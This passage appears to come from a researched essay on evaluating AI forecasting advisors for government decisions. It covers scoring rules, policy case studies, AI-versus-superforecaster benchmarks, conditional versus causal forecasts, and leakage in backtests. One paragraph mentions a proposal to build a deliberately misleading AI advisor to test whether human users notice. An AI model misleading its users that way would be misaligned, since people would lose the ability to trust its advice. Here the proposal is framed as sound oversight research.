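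Even these short forecasts took years to turn into a published record. In a Policy Options article about the results, Mandel wrote that he and Barnes had set out to study the question seven years earlier. Few agencies have followed Canada's example. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reported that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, so they don't know how good their forecasts are.

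Open Philanthropy did start recording its own predictions, as *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes. When staff recommended a grant, they could add predictions, such as a 70% chance that the recipient would have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, staff had judged 743 true or false. The Brier score for those was 0.217, not much better than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

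The gap between that and the Canadian score may partly reflect a difference in effort. Most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts took seconds or minutes, while managers and often colleagues reviewed the Canadian ones. Open Philanthropy's staff also usually scored their own predictions, which could have inflated the results. Just over half of the predictions they made with more than 90% confidence came true, but there were only eight, too few to draw a firm conclusion from.

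Accuracy didn't fall as the time span grew, but the long-range questions may have been easier. Prieto suspected that staff had avoided those that looked too difficult. About half of the predictions were for no more than two years ahead, and only 13% were for four years or more.

The predictions were mostly about whether a recipient would reach a milestone, and rarely about whether the grant had done any good. In an internal document that Prieto quoted, Muehlhauser had acknowledged that Open Philanthropy might never know whether a grant *caused* a recipient's success, but said it could at least check whether the events it predicted had happened.

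### A housing policy that took twenty years to judge

The US tested one housing policy with a randomised experiment called Moving to Opportunity. Between 1994 and 1998, the federal housing department enrolled about 4,600 families living in public housing in poor parts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. It assigned them at random to three groups. One group received rent vouchers that they could use only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%. Another received ordinary, unrestricted vouchers, and a control group received no voucher.

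Early studies, published from 2001 to 2011, found that moving improved adults' health and sense of well-being but did not raise the earnings or employment of adults or older teenagers. The younger children were not yet old enough for researchers to measure their adult earnings.

*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) matched the families to tax records and looked at those younger children again. In the control group, people who had been under 13 at the start earned an average of $11,270 a year in their mid-twenties. People in the same age group whose families had been offered a low-poverty voucher earned $12,894, or $1,624 more. Only about half of those families used the voucher, so the estimated gain for children who moved was larger, at $3,477, or 31%. The offer also raised the share who attended college between ages 18 and 20 from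 16.5% to 19%.

For children who were 13 to 18 at the start, the offer lowered average earnings by $967, though that difference could easily be chance. Their college attendance fell from 15.6% to 11.4%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Chetty and colleagues explained the contrast with the younger children by time spent in the new neighbourhood. The younger children moved at about eight and the older ones at about fifteen, which gave the younger group about seven more years of childhood there. The researchers also suggested that the disruption of moving may have harmed the teenagers.

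Suppose that in 1994 three advisors had each forecast the probability that the low-poverty voucher would clearly raise earnings, separately for adults, teenagers and younger children. The optimist said 80% for every group and the sceptic said 20%. The third, who thought childhood was what mattered, said 20% for adults and teenagers and 80% for younger children. This table shows what their Brier scores would have been if someone had scored the adult forecasts in 2001, added those for teenagers in 2011, and added those for younger children in 2015, when Chetty and colleagues first presented their findings.

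| Advisor | 2001 | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Sceptic | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Advisor who favoured early moves | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

For fourteen years, the sceptic and the advisor who favoured early moves had identical, excellent scores. Yet they would have given opposite advice about families with young children, and a government that followed the sceptic would have ended a policy that was helping those children. The optimist was right about the younger children but scored worse than a coin toss throughout this period. A single later result distinguished the sceptic from the advisor who favoured early moves, and it supported the latter by only 4 to 1.

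A government that didn't want to wait for earnings data might have used school results as an early sign of later earnings. That would have misled it, because the experiment produced no substantial difference in academic achievement, according to *Assessing the Impact of Neighborhood Conditions on Neurodevelopmental Disorders during Childhood*. College attendance would have correctly indicated the direction of the effect on earnings, but an eight-year-old takes about ten years to reach college.

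*Creating Moves to Opportunity* (Bergman, Chetty and colleagues, 2024) tested whether information, money and help with the housing search would get families with vouchers to move to areas where poor children tend to do well. The share who moved to such areas rose from 15% to 53%. Researchers could measure those moves quickly, but they will again have to wait until the children grow up to measure their earnings.

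### A policy with no comparison group

Waiting solved the problem in Moving to Opportunity because the experiment had a control group from the start. Nuclear deterrence, the policy of keeping nuclear weapons to make rivals afraid to attack, has been in place much longer, but people still disagree about whether it works. Supporters can point out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and critics can reply that this was luck.

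The 77 years since 1949 without a nuclear war are weak evidence about the yearly risk. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year and each year were independent, the chance of getting through 77 years without one would be about 46%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 93%. The absence of nuclear war therefore favours the lower figure by only about 2 to 1, even though the two risks differ by a factor of ten. As Tetlock and colleagues put it, forecasters get poor feedback from "a single run of history".

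Even if everyone agreed on the risk of war, they would still have to work out how much deterrence had reduced it. Trade, alliances and the memory of the Second World War may also have kept the peace. Because nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons, another 77 years of observation wouldn't remove this confounding.

Expertise didn't settle the dispute either. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked their forecasters to rate deterrence from 1 (extremely fragile) to 9 (extremely robust). The nuclear experts averaged 4.8 and the other forecasters 4.7, with wide disagreement inside both groups. Near misses in the Cold War don't clearly add evidence, because people who thought deterrence fragile also counted many more of them. It's hard to tell whether the near misses shaped their view or their view shaped the count.

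The same forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The experts said 5% on average and the others 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If there had been a nuclear war in those ten years, the experts' Brier score over the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73 (lower is better). A minister choosing advisors by their record would then have dropped the experts, although neither result would show what the actual risk was in 1997.

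### Agreeing on what counts as success

Moving to Opportunity had random assignment and more than a decade of follow-up, yet people who accept all its results can still disagree about whether it succeeded. A finance ministry might be pleased that younger children whose families were offered a low-poverty voucher later paid about $184 more each in income tax per year, while an education ministry might worry about the teenagers who didn't go to college.

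A health ministry would have a harder time deciding. A 2014 study by Kessler and colleagues, which appears in the review *Leveraging the Social Determinants of Health*, followed up children who had been eight or younger at the start and were by then teenagers. Compared with boys in the control group, boys in the low-poverty voucher group had 2.2 times the odds of depression and 3.1 times the odds of conduct disorder. Girls with ordinary vouchers had about 40% lower odds of depression. Few people would have predicted the result for boys, since observational studies consistently link poor neighbourhoods with more psychiatric disorders among the young. These boys were in the age group whose earnings later rose, so the policy may have made some of them unhappier as teenagers and better paid as adults.

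More data cannot settle how many dollars of adult income make up for a case of teenage depression, because the disagreement is about values. An advisor's score will therefore depend on whose values the judges use. An advisor who had promised better lives for poor children could claim success because of their earnings, while a critic could say the promise was broken, citing the boys' mental health.

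A government can reduce the problem by choosing its measures of success before the policy starts, but it may then miss benefits it didn't choose to measure. If it had chosen adult earnings in 1994, it would have judged Moving to Opportunity a failure and never counted the gains to younger children. But somebody could probably have found a success somewhere if the government had waited for the results before choosing. Researchers had already split the families by age, sex, race and city, which makes twelve subgroups. Twelve independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 46% chance of showing at least one effect when none exists.

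Chetty and colleagues addressed this objection in two ways. They had gone back to the experiment to test a prediction from their separate study of about five million families who moved, which was that younger children would gain more. They also tested all five of their main outcomes together, allowing for the many subgroups, and found that a result as strong as theirs would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A stricter judge could still point to their test of individual earnings alone, which gave about an 11% probability of seeing such differences across the subgroups if the low-poverty voucher had no effect in any of them. The same test on household income gave a probability under 1%. Whether an advisor is judged right can therefore depend on whether the measure is a person's own earnings or their household's income, and hardly anyone in 1994 would have thought to specify which.

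## Scores on short-range forecasts

Questions about the next few months avoid most of these difficulties. Everyone can agree in advance how to count the cars Tesla delivers in a quarter, the answer arrives within weeks, and an AI system can answer hundreds of such questions in a season. A government could therefore have a large scored record for a new AI advisor before the developer retires it. The best AI systems already have very good records of this kind. But a minister deciding on a one-year delay needs advice about what her choice would change over the coming years, not forecasts of what will happen in the next few months.

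### How a live test works

In a live test, the organisers write each question and say what will settle it. Forecasters then give their probabilities before anyone knows the answer, so no AI system can have learned it in training. Once the answer is known, the organisers score each probability.

An early 2026 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, included a question on whether OpenAI would file its initial paperwork for a stock-market listing before March 15. Suppose a bot (an AI system that enters forecasts automatically) gave this a 10% chance and a person gave it 30%. If OpenAI files in time, the bot's Brier score is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, and the person's is 0.49. If it doesn't, the bot scores 0.01 and the person 0.09. A single question is weak evidence of which of them is better. If the real chance was 20%, both were ten percentage points off and both had an expected score of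 0.17, yet either outcome makes one of them look clearly better.

Forecasting tests average scores over many questions. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, uses 500 in each round. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are *market questions*, which come from prediction platforms and mostly concern one-off events. Forecasters in different rounds answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score that the market price would have received from the forecaster's Brier score. A result below zero means that the forecaster beat the market.

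### Level with the best human forecasters

*Superforecasters* are people with some of the best records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that they had a better Brier score on ForecastBench than the best AI model, 0.081 against 0.101. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

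Parity seems to have come sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

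The human data in this comparison are old, and the sample is small. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed the scores from the public data. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one round of questions in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. On those 57, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a lead of 0.0173. Cassi's system led the market by 0.0220, but on different, later questions. Both leads are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of about 0.002 to 0.035 for the humans and 0.006 to 0.040 for Cassi. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

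A more serious problem for the minister is that ForecastBench shows its forecasters a recent market price for each market question. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it after allowing for the number of tests. ForecastBench also tests a set of plain AI models with and without the price. Those models typically scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. Most strategic questions have no market price, so a score that depends on having one is poor evidence about strategic advice.

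Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raised similar objections to the parity claim. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its points are easy to check. Superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, but those in the 2024 round worked largely alone. Some of the market questions also have little to do with policy, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

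Metaculus provides better evidence because it pays a team of ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", to answer some of the same questions as the bots in the same season, and it hides their answers from the bots. Its spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions that resolved between January and May. The Pros answered 99 of these questions. Metaculus compared the Pros with a team of ten bots, which it chose by their results on the other questions so that luck on the shared ones couldn't affect the choice.

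The comparison uses a *head-to-head score*, which on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros'. Zero means the two teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, which means they gave the actual outcomes about 18% less probability than the Pros did. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25, or about 1% less, with a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37. Even the lower end of that interval means only about 5% less probability.

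The gap narrowed further the next season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a score of −0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from zero. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, at −12.08, so the result applies only to the best AI systems. Four of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

AI systems have also won an open competition against people. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works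 with one of the AI companies, compared such tournaments to exhibition matches. The cup is weaker evidence than the Metaculus comparison with the Pros, but it supports the same conclusion.

The best AI systems are probably about as good as the best human forecasters at predicting public events a few months ahead. A minister who wants to know whether a rival company will release its model by June can reasonably ask one of these systems.

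### From months to years

In the Forethought essay, Finnveden divided forecasts into short-range (tomorrow's news), medium-range (one to twelve months) and long-range (over a year), where there are no outcomes to learn from. Nearly all the evidence from the recent tournaments concerns short-range or medium-range forecasts.

Finnveden proposed using medium-range forecasts to learn which ways of reasoning work for long-range ones. Researchers would tell different systems to reason in different ways, check that they did, and see which systems' forecasts came true. The lessons would carry over to longer ranges only if people could understand them. A lesson such as "arguments from analogy tend to work badly" might also hold for a ten-year forecast, but if researchers know only that some enormous prompt gets good results, they can't tell whether it would still work. Finnveden also wanted experiments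 in which a team makes an AI advisor as subtly misleading as it can, to see whether the people taking its advice notice. If they don't notice on medium-range questions, they shouldn't expect to notice on long-range ones.

The value of short-range scores for judging long-range advice depends on how closely skill at the two ranges is related. Let *r* be the correlation, across advisors, between accuracy on short-range and long-range questions. It is 1 if the two have a perfect increasing linear relationship and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Knowing an advisor's short-range skill perfectly explains *r*² of the variance in long-range skill and leaves 1 − *r*² unexplained. At *r* = 0.5, 75% of the variance is unexplained.

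The table shows what this means for someone choosing an advisor, assuming both kinds of skill follow a normal distribution. The right-hand column is for an advisor two standard deviations above average at short-range forecasting, or in about the top 2%.

| *r* | Variance left unexplained | Chance that the better of two advisors at short range is also better at long range | Chance that a top-2% short-range advisor is below average at long range |
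|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 60% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 75% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 86% | under 0.1% |

At *r* = 0.5, picking the advisor with the better short-range record gives the minister the better long-range advisor two times out of three. That is useful, but far from showing that the advisor is good. She also can't measure short-range skill perfectly. If a fifth of the variation in short-range scores is luck, the unexplained share of the variation in long-range skill rises from 75% to 80%.

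Nobody seems to have published a value of *r* for AI systems. Tetlock and colleagues' 25-year forecasts came from people, and AI forecasters good enough to test haven't existed for long. Experts surveyed for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) thought the effectiveness of long-term forecasting was important, but rated it the least feasible to study of the research questions they were given in that field.

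The closest measurement comes from simulated games. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) had 28 language models forecast quantities such as a player's treasury, territory and population over seven time spans. At the shortest span, models with higher general capability made better forecasts, with a rank correlation of +0.67. At the longest, they made *worse* ones, with a correlation of −0.42. This isn't *r*, because it relates each kind of accuracy to general capability and not to the other kind. But it does limit what *r* could have been in those games. If capability has correlation *a* with short-range accuracy and *b* with long-range accuracy across the same models, then

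$$r\le ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With *a* = 0.67 and *b* = −0.42, *r* can be at most about 0.39, which would leave 85% of the variance unexplained. But the estimate of *b* is rough, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02, and at −0.02 the ceiling on *r* rises to about 0.73. It is also unclear whether the real world resembles the games in this respect. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the model with the best scores on next month's events will also be best on the next decade's.

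The evidence about people is somewhat more encouraging. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) found that a full set of cognitive tests correlated with forecasting accuracy at about 0.7. General ability evidently matters for forecasting, and might matter at every range. But that correlation leaves about half the variance unexplained, and the tests weren't used to predict accuracy decades ahead.

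Habits that improve short-range forecasts can make long-range ones worse, which is one reason to expect a low *r* for strategic questions. For example, Metaculus reminds its own bots in their instructions that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is excellent advice for a three-month forecast but could be disastrous during a rapid takeoff.

Forecasts about AI itself may already show this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 post that drew on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. The post suggests that the usual method of starting from past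 frequencies may work worse for AI than reasoning from a big idea, such as that more computing power reliably produces better models.

Some of the experts disagreed that the method was flawed. All AI capabilities tend to advance together, so years of underestimates might amount to one large mistake, like the dozen wrong calls in the minister's record that all came from misjudging the speed of AI. That may be so, but her question about delay depends on the speed of AI progress, so the mistake would affect her advice either way. Simply telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't seem to help. According to the experts, the forecaster then raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what fast progress would imply.

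### From predicting events to comparing actions

Even if an advisor could forecast the next five years perfectly, the minister would still not know whether to delay the system, because she needs to compare delaying it with not delaying it, and she can only do one of them.

People usually try to answer with two conditional forecasts, one for each option. For example, an advisor might put the chance of a serious AI accident at 5% if the government delays and 7% if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and didn't seem to fully understand the concept. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

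Better conditional forecasts would still not be enough, as an example from FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows. A staff member at FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause an event with over $1 billion in damages if the US passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing the training of frontier AI, and if it didn't. The model answered 62% with a pause and 8% without one. It had put the chance of a pause at only 1.5%, and reasoned that one would almost certainly follow some severe shock, so in a world with a pause, something has probably already gone badly wrong. A policymaker who saw only the two conditional forecasts could wrongly conclude that a pause makes disaster about eight times as likely.

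Both forecasts could be right even if a pause makes everyone safer. The invented numbers below show how. In this example, a "shock" is an alarming event that makes both a pause and later damage more likely.

| | Chance of this case | Chance that a pause passes | Chance of damage with a pause | Chance of damage without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 2% | 60% | 76% | 90% |
| No shock | 98% | 0.3% | 5% | 7% |

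A pause lowers the chance of damage in both rows. But about 80% of the pauses follow a shock, so the chance of damage is about 62% given a pause and about 8% given no pause, much as in the model's answer. To find the effect of a pause, we have to hold the chance of a shock fixed. Averaging each damage column over a 2% chance of a shock gives 6.4% with a pause and 8.7% without. The policymaker should see a benefit of about two percentage points, but the conditional forecasts appear to show a harm of 54 points.

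Scoring the forecasts would make this problem worse. When a pause passes, an advisor that says 62% has an expected Brier score of about 0.24, while one that gives the causal figure of 6.4% has an expected score of about 0.54, which is worse. If developers train an advisor on how its conditional forecasts turn out, they will push it towards 62%, even though that figure is more misleading as advice.

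One remedy is to ask for more forecasts. Astral Codex Ten describes building a causal forecast from conditional ones. The AI holds each combination of relevant circumstances fixed and gives a probability of the outcome under each possible decision. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which would be unreasonable to ask of a person but takes an AI system little effort. At least one company does something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. Someone must also choose the right circumstances. The original error remains if the shock isn't among them, and holding fixed something that the pause itself changes, such as how many dangerous models companies release, leaves out part of the pause's benefit.

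FutureSearch has a simpler approach, which it calls *decision forecasts*. It tells its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical in which other people react realistically. FutureSearch says this gives causal answers if a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. These conditions make sense because if the forecaster already knows why the decision-maker is choosing, learning which option she picks reveals little else about the world, and there is no hidden shock to infer from her choice.

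Grantmaking fits the conditions well, since one funder decides soon, already has the application and can't easily get the money back. The minister's decision fits them badly because she probably needs the agreement of her cabinet and perhaps of parliament, and the government could drop the delay a month later. FutureSearch acknowledges that it hasn't fixed its own example of a pause on AI training.

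There is also little evidence that decision forecasts estimate a decision's effects correctly. FutureSearch cites its forecaster's track record, but that record covers ordinary questions. It says the causal reasoning it has observed appears to work as well as that of a great human forecaster giving advice. FutureSearch is judging a product it sells, however, and it reports no test against known effects. Such a test requires a case where someone can see what happens under both options. The Forecasting Research Institute is looking for one in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change a single decision and play on.

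## Tests on past and simulated events

A minister who can't wait for the results of today's decisions could test an advisor on past decisions with known results. In a *backtest*, a system forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. Investors have long tested trading strategies this way. The method is attractive for strategic advice because a tester can immediately score a ten-year forecast that starts in 2002.

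### How a backtest works

In a test on past events, the tester picks a date, withholds all later material from the AI system, asks for a forecast or recommendation as of that date, and scores it against what happened. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 1,568 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The system answers each question on several past dates, usually between three and ten. On each date it can search a store of 18.8 million news articles, but only those dated that day or earlier. It then gives a probability for each possible answer, and the software scores it immediately. Researchers can later test new models on the same questions and dates.

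Twelve models forecast 230 events from March to May 2026. All twelve did better with search than without it, and their forecasts with search improved as each event went on. The best model's Brier score was still 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market price on the same dates. (Most of the questions had more than two possible answers, so these scores aren't comparable with the yes-or-no scores in earlier sections.)

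Those events all began and ended within three months. A backtest covering years would be more useful to a minister. Suppose a finance ministry wants to know how two advisors would have handled the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis. It sets the date at December 31, 2002, and gives them only statistics, books and news from before then. It asks for the chance that, before 2013, the US will have a recession lasting at least a year, and whether banks should have to hold more capital to absorb losses. One advisor estimates 30% and recommends requiring more capital, while the other estimates 10% and recommends leaving the rules alone.

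The recession that began in December 2007 lasted eighteen months, so the advisor that gave a 30% probability scores 0.49 and the one that gave 10% scores 0.81. The ministry has both scores the same afternoon, but it can't score the recommendations because nobody saw the same years with higher capital requirements.

### Later knowledge in the model

The bigger problem with this example is that every current AI model was trained on text about 2008. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data supposedly end, and a tester could use only questions about later events. Paleka and colleagues warn that these dates are unreliable. When they asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, it did not identify one, in line with its stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave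 the correct date of November 15. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or, more strictly, using only events after the model's release, but either rule would exclude every long-range question about the past.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, worked out how much a little later knowledge can distort a score. Suppose a model's honest probability is *p*, the outcome is *Y* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and half-remembered information pulls the forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome. The forecast becomes (1 − *w*)*p* + *wY*, which shrinks the gap to the outcome by a factor of 1 − *w*. Because the Brier score squares that gap, the improvement is

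$$(p-Y)^2\times w(2-w)$$

This removes 75% of the honest error at *w* = 0.5 and about half at *w* = 0.3. At *w* = 0.5, the advisor that honestly gave the long recession a 10% chance would say 55% and score about 0.20. It would beat the better forecaster, which honestly said 30%.

The formula also implies that leakage helps most with surprises, because the error without leakage is largest there. This is a problem for tests of strategic advice, since foreseeing surprises is much of what a government wants from an advisor.

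Zhang and Stadie tested this by deliberately leaking answers into a model's training data. They further trained two copies of an open model on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), except that they removed the outcomes of forecasting questions from one copy's documents. A single document with the answer improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the score improved by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula overestimated the effect on the hardest questions but got the pattern right.

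Leakage that nobody planted is much harder to find. The usual check compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, and treats better scores on the earlier ones as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie ran an equivalent check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have seen the answers. The check still flagged four of the five for leakage. Models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoffs, so their scores fall as questions get further past the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie also proved that scores alone can't separate this effect from leakage, however many questions there are.

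A tester therefore needs something outside the backtest for comparison, such as forecasts that similar models made before the answers existed. Zhang and Stadie used such forecasts and found a sudden change of 0.078 in GPT-5.5's relative score at its December 2025 cutoff, which suggests leakage. That figure may exaggerate how much the leak helped, because the same kind of estimate was about twice the true average improvement in the planted experiment. The researchers found no significant leakage in several other leading models, but their tests could easily miss an effect smaller than about 0.05. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.02 between superforecasters and the best AI model in October 2025.

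Good results on events a model has read about can also hide weak forecasting. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave models background knowledge about scientific events from before and after their cutoffs. The background helped a great deal with the earlier events. It also helped with the later ones, but large gaps in forecasting remained.

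### Web pages that changed after their date

An advisor also needs to look things up, and most testers have relied on a search engine's date filter to hide later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) audited these filters using 393 resolved questions from Metaculus. The researchers searched Google for pages from before each question opened, and had an AI model check nearly 39,000 results for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave a major clue to the outcome, and for 41%, at least one gave the answer. The rates were higher for DuckDuckGo, at 81% and 55%.

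One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a 2017 database whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. For a question about war between the US and Iran, a timeline running to 2025 revealed the answer because it included no war. The date printed on a page can also be unreliable. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023.

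El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions from 2025. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, barely better than answering 50% every time and almost the same as without any search. With pages that gave major clues or the answer, its score was 0.108. A ministry that saw only the second score might think the model was an excellent forecaster. The average distortion in a backtest would be smaller, because all 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer.

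Search results for older dates contain later information more often, because owners have had longer to edit their pages. About 46% of the Google results for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. The share would probably be even higher in a search for material from before 2003.

A frozen store of articles like Forecast-Dojo's prevents later edits, but the order of the search results can still reveal information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018 and found the Wuhan Institute of Virology near the top, although it became world-famous only with COVID-19. Forecast-Dojo mostly avoids this problem because its search model dates from 2025 and its test events from 2026. A 2002 backtest would need a search tool that uses no later information, such as one that only counts matching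 words, and such a tool might return much less useful results.

### Questions chosen with hindsight

Even a perfectly sealed system can sometimes work out the answer from the question. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the visitor couldn't know it yet. A real example is a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so when a backtest was run in 2025, only "no" could have been confirmed. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had this flaw, and at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid it by keeping only questions for which they could by now have confirmed every possible answer.

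Questions written after the event from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers mostly cover things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that beforehand. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of the dataset's questions were similarly over-specific, and even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

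For strategic questions, hindsight is most likely to influence the test through the choice of subject. Few people would ask a 2002 advisor about American mortgages unless they knew that something later went wrong with them. The ministry could take its questions from documents of the time, such as the agendas of its own 2002 meetings, and include all the worries that never came true. This would test whether the advisor can pick out the important danger from a long list.

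Leaky models, leaky pages and badly chosen questions mostly inflate scores, and a single test can have all three flaws. Cleaning the data can add to the problem. Suppose a page carried a misleading report that its owner later corrected. Paleka and colleagues point out that if a filter discards the corrected page, the advisor never sees the misleading report that would have fooled a forecaster at the time.

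### Models that stop at a date

The cleanest fix is to train a model only on text from before the chosen date. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, points out that training a modern model further on old books doesn't create a real cutoff, because the model keeps what it learned before.

*DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve small language models, one for each yearly training-data cutoff from 2013 to 2024. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained larger models with cutoffs in the same years. Other models have much earlier cutoffs. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913, and Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, set their model's cutoff at the end of 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about models trained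 on Polish text from before 1918, mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

The table compares the models by number of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and amount of training text. The right-hand column gives the share of easy grade-school science questions that each model answers correctly. Guessing would get about 25%.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Science questions |
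|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT | Each year, 2013–2024 | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion per model | 52% |
| Kelly and colleagues' largest | Each year, 2013–2024 | 4 billion | 1 trillion | 54% |
| Ranke-4B | Several, 1913–1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion | No comparable figure |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 56% |

The scores come from three research teams whose methods may differ somewhat, so small differences mean little. But ordinary models with about four billion parameters score 77% to 82%, and even those are much smaller than the systems a government would consult. Kelly and colleagues argue that most of the gap is due to scale and would shrink with larger models. That may be true for a 2024 cutoff, but a 1930 cutoff limits the supply of text. Even so, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect over a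 trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

Some later information also got into these models. Talkie can name the American president in 1936 and state that Germany was divided after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a library catalogue that dated a long-running series by its first year. Talkie's developers also used a modern AI model to evaluate its answers during conversational training, which inevitably added some modern influence.

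A model with a 1930 cutoff also differs from a well-informed person in 1930. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, when asked about the world in 2026, predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. This is probably partly because much of the text in old archives is decades older than the cutoff. Most of TypewriterLM's training text, for example, dates from the nineteenth century.

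Talkie also predicted that a second world war was unlikely. This was wrong, but someone could reasonably have believed it in 1930, and one answer can't show whether the model reasons badly. Levine and colleagues ran a broader test, measuring the probability the model assigned to the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The probabilities were lower for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and levelled off for later events. This suggests that the cutoff mostly works, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have advised anyone on what to do.

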